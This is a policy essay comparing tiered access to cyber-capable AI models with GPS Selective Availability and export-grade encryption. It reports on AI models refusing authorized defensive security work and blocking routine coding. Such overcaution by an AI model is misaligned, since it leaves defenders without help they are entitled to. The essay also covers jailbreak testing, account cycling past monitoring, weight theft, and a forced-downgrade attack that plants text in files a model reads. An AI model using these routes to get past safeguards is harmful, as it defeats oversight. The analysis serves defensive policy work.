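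Porteous and Kaplan think there is no plan for replacing today's AI safeguards. Research on more durable methods, such as better evaluations and ways to verify who is using computing power, proceeds "on the budget and timescale of a side project". For the long run, they favor targeted denial, in which companies check their customers' identities, refuse service to known bad actors and monitor use.

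Targeted denial suits hosted models but cannot stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own computer. The lasting protection against hacking with such models is software with fewer flaws, so the value of a restricted lead depends largely on how many flaws defenders fix before it ends.

### How much defenders can repair during a lead

Suppose a restricted model's lead lasts L months, and in each month defenders repair a share r of the flaws that remain. The share repaired by the end is

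share repaired = 1 − (1 − r)^L

The table applies this to four lengths of lead. Two months is roughly the time from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, and five months is roughly the time from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3. Seven months is the top of Epoch AI's latest estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity.

| Repaired each month | 2 months | 5 months | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
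| 5% | 10% | 23% | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 52% | 72% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 79% | 93% |
| 30% | 51% | 83% | 92% | 99% |

Faster repair can make up for a shorter lead. Defenders who fix 20 percent a month fix more in five months than those who fix 5 percent a month do in twelve. The rate varies widely in practice. A browser may update itself within days, while a hospital may run unpatched equipment for years.

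The formula overstates the defenders' progress in two ways. It assumes that repairs begin at once, but defenders first have to find the flaws, check them and write the fixes. If that takes two of the five months, a monthly repair rate of 20 percent fixes 49 percent of the flaws instead of 67 percent. The formula also ignores the new flaws that programmers keep introducing. If each month adds new ones equal to 5 percent of the original number, the total after five months is half the original number instead of a third.

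An attacker may also need only one flaw to get in. If a system starts with five such flaws and each has a 67 percent chance of repair, the chance that defenders fix all five is 0.67⁵, or about 14 percent. After 12 months at the same rate, that chance rises to about 70 percent. A few extra months can therefore raise the chance that a system is fully repaired much more than they raise the share of flaws repaired.

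Publishing a fix can even help attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacker could read files and steal saved passwords if a victim simply loaded a web page. Defenders can therefore count a flaw as repaired only when users have installed the fix, and until then the published fix may make the flaw easier for an open-weight model to exploit.

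## Whether the tiers can be enforced

A company that hosts an AI model can tell who is using the model and cut off a single hostile user. The Air Force had no such means of enforcement for the civilian GPS signal.

The company loses this control once someone downloads the weights, and the US government has done little to close that gap. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration's framework for frontier AI relies on developers' voluntary cooperation and leaves out open models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models.

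### Keys for allies and civil agencies

The Pentagon enforced the military tier of GPS at the receiver. Pace and colleagues explain that a military receiver had faster circuits to find the military code, security-approved chips and cables to handle the code's encrypted form, and cryptographic keys. A commercial manufacturer could copy the circuits but not the keys. The keys also made the whole receiver a controlled item that its owner had to protect.

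In 1995 the military still loaded the keys into each receiver by hand, although the National Research Council noted that the Defense Department was working on electronic delivery. Changing keys more often shortens the time a stolen one is useful, but an army with 10,000 receivers that changed keys every month would have to load them by hand 120,000 times a year.

Troops who lacked keyed receivers could not buy them privately. Porteous and Kaplan write that American forces had only 550 portable military receivers when the Gulf War began, and that soldiers reportedly asked their parents to mail them civilian ones. The Defense Department also bought several thousand civilian receivers. It could not waive a purchasing rule that applied to them, so Japan had to buy many of the receivers and pass them on.

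The United States always shared the military tier with allies, supplying them with security devices for GPS receivers through approved arms sales and cooperative programs. Most of the devices went to NATO forces in Europe, and others went to Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and Israel. Some American civil agencies also applied for access and got it, including the Coast Guard, the Forest Service, NASA and the National Science Foundation.

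Private organizations faced a stricter test. In 1989 a Senate report said the government should consider them case by case and admit an applicant only if:

1. access was in the national interest,
2. the applicant had no other reasonable way to get an equivalent capability, and
3. the applicant could meet the security requirements.

Pace and colleagues argued that if the government found that one airport or telephone company met the first condition by serving the national interest, it would struggle to explain why the next one did not. The second condition probably excluded more applicants each year, because commercial correction services were giving civilians an alternative. Admitting more users would have raised the cost of managing keys and the risk that someone would lose one. The Defense Department considered charging an annual fee and letting approved private firms supply the keys.

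### What testers got past the safeguards

The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depends on how well Fable's safeguards resist jailbreaks. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviors.

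Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past them tends to reach something harmless. For Fable 5, the company made this safety margin much larger than for any earlier model and doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch.

The launch results, as Anthropic reported them, varied with the skill of the tester:

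- An outside partner sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defenses. Fable complied with none, even when the partner combined them with any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.
- An automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could start over when blocked. Fable resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. The tasks were mostly simple, and the company had seen no success on complex, realistic ones.
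- A bounty program, which paid outsiders for successful jailbreaks, produced no universal one in more than 1,000 hours of testing.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress toward a universal jailbreak within a brief first round of testing.

AISI's partial success is more informative than the bounty hunters' failure. The bounty program's thousand hours amount to about half a year of work for one person, while Anthropic put the number of people with access to its model in the hundreds of millions. If there were 200 million users and one in a million spent an hour a day trying, they would match the program's hours in five days. Most of them would be less skilled than the bounty hunters, but AISI's experts made progress quickly and might well succeed fully with more time.

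Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published three days after the launch, that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. By then its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organizations had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. On June 30 Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak.

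Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic classed this as minor. It reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but raised more false alarms in routine programming. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

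### Why the number of accounts matters

A safeguard that blocks 99 percent of attempts would be weak if attackers could keep trying unnoticed. At a 1 percent chance per attempt, they would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts and a 90 percent chance after 230. A hosted model's owner can notice the failures, though. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the company closes the account with probability d. The chance of success before closure is then

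P = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

An attacker with several accounts can start again after each closure. The table assumes that p is 1 percent and that attempts are independent.

| Chance of closure after each failure | Success with 1 account | Success with 10 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 10% | 9% | 62% |
| 20% | 5% | 39% |

The top row resembles GPS, where nobody could stop a civilian from trying new ways to correct the signal. The other rows suggest that monitoring can protect a model better than a small improvement to its classifiers, but only if a banned user cannot easily return. The formula probably exaggerates an attacker's chances, since an approach that has failed many times is likely to fail again. One success may also achieve little, because a real attack takes many steps and the attacker would have to get each sensitive step past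 the classifiers.

Opening a new account on the public tier takes little effort. Anthropic's reports of large-scale attempts to copy Claude suggest that organized groups can collect answers in bulk, at least until the company notices them.

The authorized tier is harder to enter because Anthropic and OpenAI review each organization that applies. But someone they did not vet may later use an approved account. An employee may lend a login to a colleague, a customer may resell access, or an intruder may take over an approved company's computers. In each case, the requests come from an account the developer trusts, so fewer safeguards apply.

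OpenAI's list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber would stop someone who bought a login and used it from elsewhere, but not a dishonest employee or an intruder already inside the approved network. To catch either one, OpenAI would have to notice that the requests had changed.

A lost GPS receiver posed a similar problem, because its keys worked for whoever held it. The military could not see that an enemy was using it, but could make it useless by changing the keys. An AI developer can see what a stolen account is doing and close it within minutes, without inconveniencing other customers.

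### Stolen weights

Anyone who stole the weights would bypass all of these controls at once, and Anthropic could not revoke the stolen copy the way the military could revoke a GPS key.

Using the same model for both tiers makes this worse, because someone who stole the weights behind Fable would also have the abilities reserved for Mythos users. Fable is a mass-market product also available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so its weights are presumably on many more machines than a model for 200 organizations would need. OpenAI's separate Cyber models partly avoid this problem, since a thief who stole only the public model would not get whatever the specialized training added.

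The size of the model file helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about three months at 1 megabit per second. A company that limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights therefore has a better chance of noticing a theft over the network, but the limit doesn't help against an insider who carries out a disk.

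A stolen model loses value as others catch up. In cybersecurity, open-weight models have recently trailed the leading released models by about four to seven months, so stealing a newly released model would give a thief roughly that much of a head start. Stealing one of the stronger models that companies keep for internal use would give a longer head start.

### The order of June 12

In June 2026 the US government tried to enforce a boundary that Anthropic had not built into its service. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued.

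On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. Scientific American reported that the order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it, and to help choose "trusted partners" who would get early access. The order described participation as voluntary. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later.

On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included Anthropic's non-citizen employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

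Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they sent requests, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening and left its older models available. A billing address or an internet connection can suggest which country someone is in, but it does not reveal citizenship, and the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. The government could thus make one company comply within hours, even though the company could not apply the rule to individual users.

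Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It thought the government had acted on the Amazon findings. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by law. It argued that if every developer had to recall models over narrow jailbreaks, new releases would essentially halt.

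Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but an outside expert agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor, had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Stamos found no risks that other public models did not also present, and that he said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis. Anthropic later reported that CAISI, which is part of the same Commerce Department that issued the order, viewed the safeguards favorably. The government may have had secret evidence, but based on what is public, the order looks out of proportion to the finding.

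The developers and the government had no common scale for rating jailbreaks. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on the first measure. A scale written by companies that want to keep selling their models may be too lenient, so its value to the government would depend on whether someone independent did the scoring.

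Access returned in stages, starting with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not mention any change for Fable. This sequence makes sense if access depended on who the users were, because officials could check a short list of organizations but not every member of the public who used Fable.

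The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic promised the government more early access to models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research, though neither side has described these promises as a formal condition for lifting the controls.

### The government's list of approved customers

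OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers on the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. The administration had requested the limit and approved the customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own threshold for dangerous capability, but acknowledged that combining it with other tools might create unforeseen risks. The company expected to widen access within weeks and said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained to O'Brien that appointees were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight."

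In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, went further, citing two people familiar with the matter who said the government now decided which organizations got the newest models. Quartz (2026) described CNBC's account of a program called Gold Eagle, under which a central government body would have to approve a company's partners before a launch. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases by private companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, noted that the White House also called participation voluntary.

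The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access after lifting the June controls. A company that has just lost its best product for 19 days may treat a request from that department as an order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

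The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the next month. Companies wanted to join its list of trusted partners, who get the most advanced models before the public does, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that outsiders did not understand the program. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other governments.

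GPS applicants in the 1990s knew more about how they would be judged. The Senate's three conditions were vague about the national interest, but they were public, so an applicant could at least address them. Secret criteria have one advantage for enforcement, since a hostile organization cannot design a front company to fit them, but they also prevent outsiders from telling whether officials are excluding dangerous organizations or merely ones they dislike.

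Washington routinely gave GPS security devices to NATO forces, but Axios reported in July that the US government was blocking allies from the most powerful AI models. A list of authorized users is easier to police if it is kept domestic, but many of the companies and agencies that defend important software are abroad.

### Refusing known actors

Porteous and Kaplan propose targeted denial, which combines identity checks, refusal of known bad actors and monitoring, and they base it on the regional jamming that replaced SA. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because jamming blocks every civilian receiver in an area, friendly or hostile, so a military doesn't need to identify anyone. To refuse bad actors, a company must know who is asking, and Anthropic could not establish that on June 12. Porteous and Kaplan cite that episode as an example of sudden, poorly prepared control, and note that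 it left other companies unaffected.

Enforcement depends heavily on how the company treats people it does not know. Mythos and Daybreak Red are open only to users the developer has approved. Refusal of identified actors instead admits everyone who is not on a list of known offenders, including attackers with no record and known attackers using a new name.

Screening the whole public for suspicious people instead would flag many harmless users. Suppose 100 of a million users are dangerous, and a check catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 95 dangerous users and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of those flagged would be dangerous. A reviewer can correct such errors among a few hundred applicants for an authorized tier, but could hardly do so among hundreds of millions of users.

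Monitoring makes the proposal more workable in cybersecurity than in biology. A hacking campaign takes many requests, which gives the company time to recognize the pattern and cut off the user. In biology, a few answers might supply the step someone was missing, and closing the account afterward would not undo that. Cutting off users could therefore replace some of the broad limits on help with hacking, but it seems a poor substitute for limits on the most dangerous biological questions.

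Developers would also have to share what they learn about misuse. Porteous and Kaplan count more than a dozen developers whose models are not far behind the best, so an attacker banned by one company could try another. Anthropic has promised to report significant patterns of misuse to the US government, which could pass on warnings, though a foreign competitor may have no reason to act on them.

### Casual, skilled and state adversaries

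In 1995 the Defense Department and the National Research Council disagreed about whether enemies would bother to correct the GPS signal, and the value of SA depended on the answer. The same question applies to each boundary around an AI model. The table gives rough judgments for a casual attacker who uses publicly known tricks, a skilled criminal group, and a state with an intelligence service.

| Boundary | Casual | Skilled | State |
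|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | Stopped those without a correction service | Did not stop | Did not stop |
| GPS encryption | Stopped | Mostly stopped, though surveyors could take some measurements | Probably stopped, unless it captured keys |
| Safeguards on a public AI model | Mostly stop | Slow down and expose to detection | Uncertain |
| Vetting for an authorized tier | Stops | Stops most, unless they take over an approved account | Weak against front companies and recruited insiders |
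| Security of the weights | Stops | Probably stops | Uncertain |

The evidence for the safeguards is strongest in the first column. Fable refused every harmful request, even those made with 30 known techniques, which is a good sign that casual attackers would fail. AISI's progress suggests that skilled attackers might succeed. None of the published tests measured what a state could do with months of work, many accounts and no concern about cost.

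Casual attackers also have the most to gain from a capable model, because they cannot write an exploit themselves. An intelligence service already employs people who can, so the same answer helps it less. For hacking, the safeguards are therefore strongest against the people the model would help most. Biology may be different, because even a state may lack people with the right expertise. Anthropic widened Fable's restrictions on biology partly because it feared that well-resourced actors would seek help with highly risky research.

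A state also has more ways around the tiers than a casual attacker does. It can steal weights, place someone inside an approved company or build its own model, and classifiers don't prevent any of these. But since the end of August, casual attackers have been able to download GLM-5.3, whose safeguards failed in most of Anthropic's tests. It may be less reliable than Mythos, but nobody can revoke their access once they have downloaded it.

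## Whether the tiers do more harm than good

Giving defenders a better AI model than the public gets makes people safer only if the defenders repair the flaws they find. So far they have found flaws much faster than anyone has repaired them, and the restrictions on everyone else have drawbacks of their own.

### What defenders found and repaired

Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for cyber defenders, use Claude Mythos to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic separately searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

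According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, about 50 members found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in roughly the first month. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities by July. Anthropic based that figure on a survey of only some members and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

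These are the company's own numbers, and they cover only discoveries. *Glasswing* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, points out that outsiders cannot count the repairs because members often patch their products quietly. Mozilla gave firmer evidence. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

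For open-source software the counts are public. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not all of the reported flaws are confirmed. Anthropic reported 1,862 after an outside review and sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, so some of those may be false alarms. The confirmed total includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not plan to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). A flaw counts as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if few users have installed it.

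Maintainers had therefore patched about 12 percent of what Anthropic reported. If Anthropic sent the reports evenly over seven months, maintainers repaired about 4 percent of the outstanding flaws each month. At that rate, defenders would repair less than a fifth of them during a five-month lead over open-weight models. The true rate may be higher, because many of the reports are recent.

Patrick Garrity reached a harsher verdict in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by the security company VulnCheck. Garrity counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000. KIberblick explains that 217 counts the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas 629 includes every fix Anthropic knows of. Garrity also took some 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people were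 finding the flaws first, but Anthropic defines duplicates as flaws that its own models found twice.

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 cataloged flaws that he could credit to Anthropic. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time, which was the aim of the program. The figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

His complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The maintainers of Curl, a widely used networking program, published their response to 34 reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated 6 as low severity and not yet assessed the other 9. Claude also tends to overstate the danger. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

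Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic and other technology companies to help maintainers cope, according to the Atlantic Council. KIberblick's much smaller project shows how much careful reporting can help. It checked each of 120 flaws and gave maintainers evidence they could reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the flaws.

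Repair also seems to depend more on who owns the code than on which model finds the flaw. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its code-scanning product, customers used Opus 4.7, which was not a restricted model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times the open-source total. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to companies fixing their own code.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust results it would not publish in detail. Mozilla's tenfold increase is evidence against his first point, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Glasswing has probably made some important software safer, but in open-source software most of the benefit depends on patches that have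 not yet been written.

### Wrongly blocked work

Selective Availability (SA), the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal, also made positions less accurate for American troops who lacked keyed receivers. AI safeguards similarly hinder the defenders they are meant to help.

The best measurements are in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which reports tests of leading models on 2,390 examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this contest, student teams protect a computer network from attack. The models refused requests containing words associated with hacking 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help with system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into.

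All of this was authorized defensive work, so every refusal was a mistake. A refusal that depends on wording is also a poor defense, because an attacker can rephrase the request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that safeguards can block harmless requests and still let through malicious ones whose purpose is disguised. Its example is a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws, which could come from the owner or an intruder.

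The competition tested models' own refusals, but Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, relies mainly on separate classifiers. Anthropic's figure, that less than 5 percent of sessions fall back to a weaker model, includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks. The company conceded at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal." After Fable returned from its suspension in July, users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic has since reduced the interruptions considerably, but it reported this as percentage reductions, so readers cannot tell how often the safeguards are still wrong.

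Results from the authorized tier give some idea of what a blocked biologist loses. Anthropic says its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that 9 of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong drug candidates. A university laboratory using Fable for the same work in June would have got answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

The obvious remedy is to approve more people. In October Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three levels and tested two of them on 50 simulated attack tasks, using Opus 5.5:

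| Access | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50 |
| Defense Access, for incident response and malware analysis | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access, which adds authorized attacks on a client's systems | 0 of 50 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Approval can therefore stop the safeguards from hindering people who test systems by attacking them. The 46 blocks under Defense Access may be correct, since the tasks simulate attacks, and the test did not measure how often the safeguards block defenders' ordinary work at that level. A third level, Specialized Access, has the fewest safeguards and is for a few organizations authorized to test safety systems.

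But someone responding to a computer break-in may not have time to wait for approval. A hospital's only computer technician, for example, may not think to apply until an attack has begun.

### Users who turn to other models

SA gave civilians a reason to buy differential corrections, and the correction networks made the policy less effective. Customers facing restrictions on AI models could likewise learn to manage without the companies that impose them.

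Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, argues that the tiers put defenders at a disadvantage. According to CyberExperts, Talos wrote that attackers can switch immediately to models they run themselves, while defenders often discover how much they depend on a provider's rules only when a refusal interrupts an urgent case. Talos pointed to the July investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model.

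The 19-day suspension of Fable gave companies a broader reason to prepare alternatives. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to identify every product that might call the suspended models, reroute those connections and record which substitutes they used. A company that has done this can change suppliers more easily next time, whatever the reason.

This is evidence of motive and preparation, but neither source measures how many customers left. Many users also had other reasons to prefer open-weight models, which can be cheaper and keep data on the user's own machines. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in late 2025 that Chinese open-weight models had handled nearly 30 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in some weeks. That was months before Mythos or Fable existed, so tiered access cannot have started the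 shift.

The effects of migration also depend on who moves. An attacker who settles for a weaker model is less dangerous, so the restriction has succeeded even though the attacker has left. When a defender does the same, the defender loses capability and nobody is safer for it. In both cases the developer can no longer see what the user does.

GPS users who bought corrections got more accurate positions than the military service offered, so they had good reason to leave the basic service. Someone who moves from Fable to an open-weight model has to do all their other work with a model that is several months behind. That should keep many ordinary customers from leaving over a few interruptions, but a security team whose main work triggers the safeguards has less to lose.

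### Other countries' own systems

Europe built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, largely because it did not want to depend on satellites controlled by the American military. The US order of June 12, 2026, which barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, raised the same concern about AI. It applied to citizens of allied and rival countries alike, and it showed foreign customers that the US government could cut off their access to a model within hours.

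The security expert Alex Stamos thought the order would help China, America's main competitor. He said that if the administration wanted to beat China, "this is about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" (Winnipeg Free Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

However, governments in Europe and Asia had started their own AI programs well before June:

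- **India** approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of more than a billion dollars for computing power, research and domestic models.
- **The European Union** announced in February 2025 that it would raise €20 billion for large computing centers, so that European companies and scientists could train advanced models.
- **South Korea** chose five teams in August 2025 to develop domestic models, with the aim of reaching at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones.

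The order cannot have caused any of these decisions, because they came before it, even if a minister now cites it to defend a 2025 budget. The stated motives included economic growth, support for local languages and less dependence on foreign suppliers, and a government can have all of these motives without ever losing access to an American model.

Better evidence of an effect would be money added after June 12, an earlier deadline, or a purchasing rule that excludes models hosted by American companies. Even then, the order's effect would be hard to separate from that of the wider dispute over trade and technology. The order plausibly strengthened programs already under way, but that is a weaker claim than saying it created rivals.

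Independence is also easier to get in AI than it was in satellite navigation. Europe needed many years and its own constellation of satellites before it could do without GPS. A government can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers the same week. The government still depends on the developer, often a Chinese company, for the next version, but nobody can switch off the one it has.

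Admitting foreign organizations to the authorized tier could ease some of these worries. In June, before the order, Anthropic promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to keep adding members in the United States and overseas. But Europe went ahead with Galileo even after SA ended, which suggests that better access would not satisfy a government that objects mainly to American control.

### An advantage for those admitted

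Under Selective Availability (SA), some American companies made money by selling corrections and were in no hurry to see the error removed. Organizations admitted to an authorized AI tier may also come to benefit from other people's exclusion.

Glasswing's members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which compete with smaller firms to sell software and security services. A small security company without access to Mythos may take longer to find the same flaws, or miss them, and lose customers to a rival that has it. Anthropic also competes in this market with Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.2.

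Members at first also had information that outsiders lacked. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's original rules kept findings inside the program, but that in May it began allowing members to share them with regulators, industry bodies and the public. The change matters to a company that uses the same vulnerable component as a member but has no access to the model that found the flaw.

Independent researchers also lose the chance to check a developer's claims. Schneier's complaint about missing details is partly about access. When only the developer and its chosen partners can use a model, they produce most of the evidence about how dangerous it is and how much good it does. The government test institutes provide some independent evidence, but they cannot replace a large community of outside researchers.

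Constantin reports that the government now has to approve members too. If so, that probably favors large companies even more, because they can afford lawyers and lobbyists.

The best reply is that the first members were large because their software is so widely used. Fixing a flaw in Windows or a major cloud service protects small businesses that have never heard of Glasswing, so a program with 50 well-chosen members can do more for public safety than one with 5,000 chosen at random. This justifies admitting the large firms first, but it is a weaker reason to keep a qualified small firm waiting months later. Anthropic has accepted applications more widely since October.

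### Whether Fable 5 added any danger

All these harms might be worth accepting if the restriction prevents serious attacks. Stamos denied that the June order prevented such attacks, because he found no risk in Fable 5 that was absent from other public models, including Chinese ones.

The government had a plausible reason to worry. Officials had grown more concerned about hacking since Anthropic warned that Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws, and Fable is built on the same model. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found then gave officials reason to doubt Fable's safeguards.

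Anthropic's tests support Stamos's view of what the researchers obtained. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already months old, could reproduce the one attack they demonstrated, so an attacker gained nothing by bypassing Fable's safeguards that way.

A bypass that does little harm can still reveal a weakness that would let more dangerous requests through. If officials feared that the Amazon technique could lead to Mythos-level help, they needed tests of whether it worked on such requests. A list of other models that could find the same flaws would not have reassured them. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the government's own testers later judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

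Stamos's objection to the order is therefore sound, but it does not show that Fable would be safe without safeguards, because Mythos 5 could write exploits that other public models could not.

The new classifier that Anthropic trained in response is harder to justify than the original safeguards, because it sends such requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. Unless Opus refuses them, the change took nothing away from attackers. It also interrupted more people doing routine programming. The classifier may still have helped by making the government willing to lift the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

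### Export-grade encryption

A restriction can also do harm long after it ends. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export only weakened versions. One method, RSA, relies on a large number being hard to split into its prime factors, and the export rules limited that number to 512 bits. Web servers had to work with both American browsers that used strong encryption and foreign ones that used weak encryption, so engineers built the weak "export-grade" modes into the standard software for secure connections.

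Washington largely dropped the limits in 2000, but many programmers left the old modes in place. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows:

1. A browser asked a website for a strong connection. An attacker on the network between them changed the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
2. The server still supported the old mode and replied with a 512-bit key.
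3. Because of a programming error, many browsers accepted the weak key even though they had not asked for it.
4. The attacker factored the key and could then read or alter the supposedly secure traffic.

In 1999 a research team needed hundreds of computers and several months to factor a number of that size. By 2015 anyone could do it in hours for about $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so breaking one key could expose many visitors. When the attack became public, more than a third of the web servers with trusted security certificates still accepted the export mode.

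Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It used the export-grade version of another method, Diffie-Hellman, in which the two sides agree on a secret key using a large prime number. Most of the vulnerable servers used one of two primes. After about a week of preparation for a given prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. Logjam exploited a weakness in the protocol's design, so even a browser without programming errors was at risk. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

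The policy was meant to keep foreigners from using strong encryption, but 15 years after it ended, it put Americans at risk too. This was possible because software all over the world included the weak mode, an attacker could force a victim to use it, and the cost of breaking it kept falling.

SA met none of these conditions for long. Once the satellites stopped adding the error, it disappeared from every receiver within minutes. A hosted AI model is similar, because the developer can remove a fallback for all users at once. But a weakened AI tier could still cause lasting harm in at least three ways.

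**Forced downgrades.** Fable's classifiers check the files and search results it reads, so an attacker could trigger them by planting suspicious text in a malicious program. A defender who asked Fable to examine the program would then get a weaker model until they switched back. This resembles the first step of FREAK, except that the defender sees a notice. An automated system, however, may continue without anyone reading the notice. The downgrades stop when the developer changes the classifier, but a break-in that the weaker model missed may continue.

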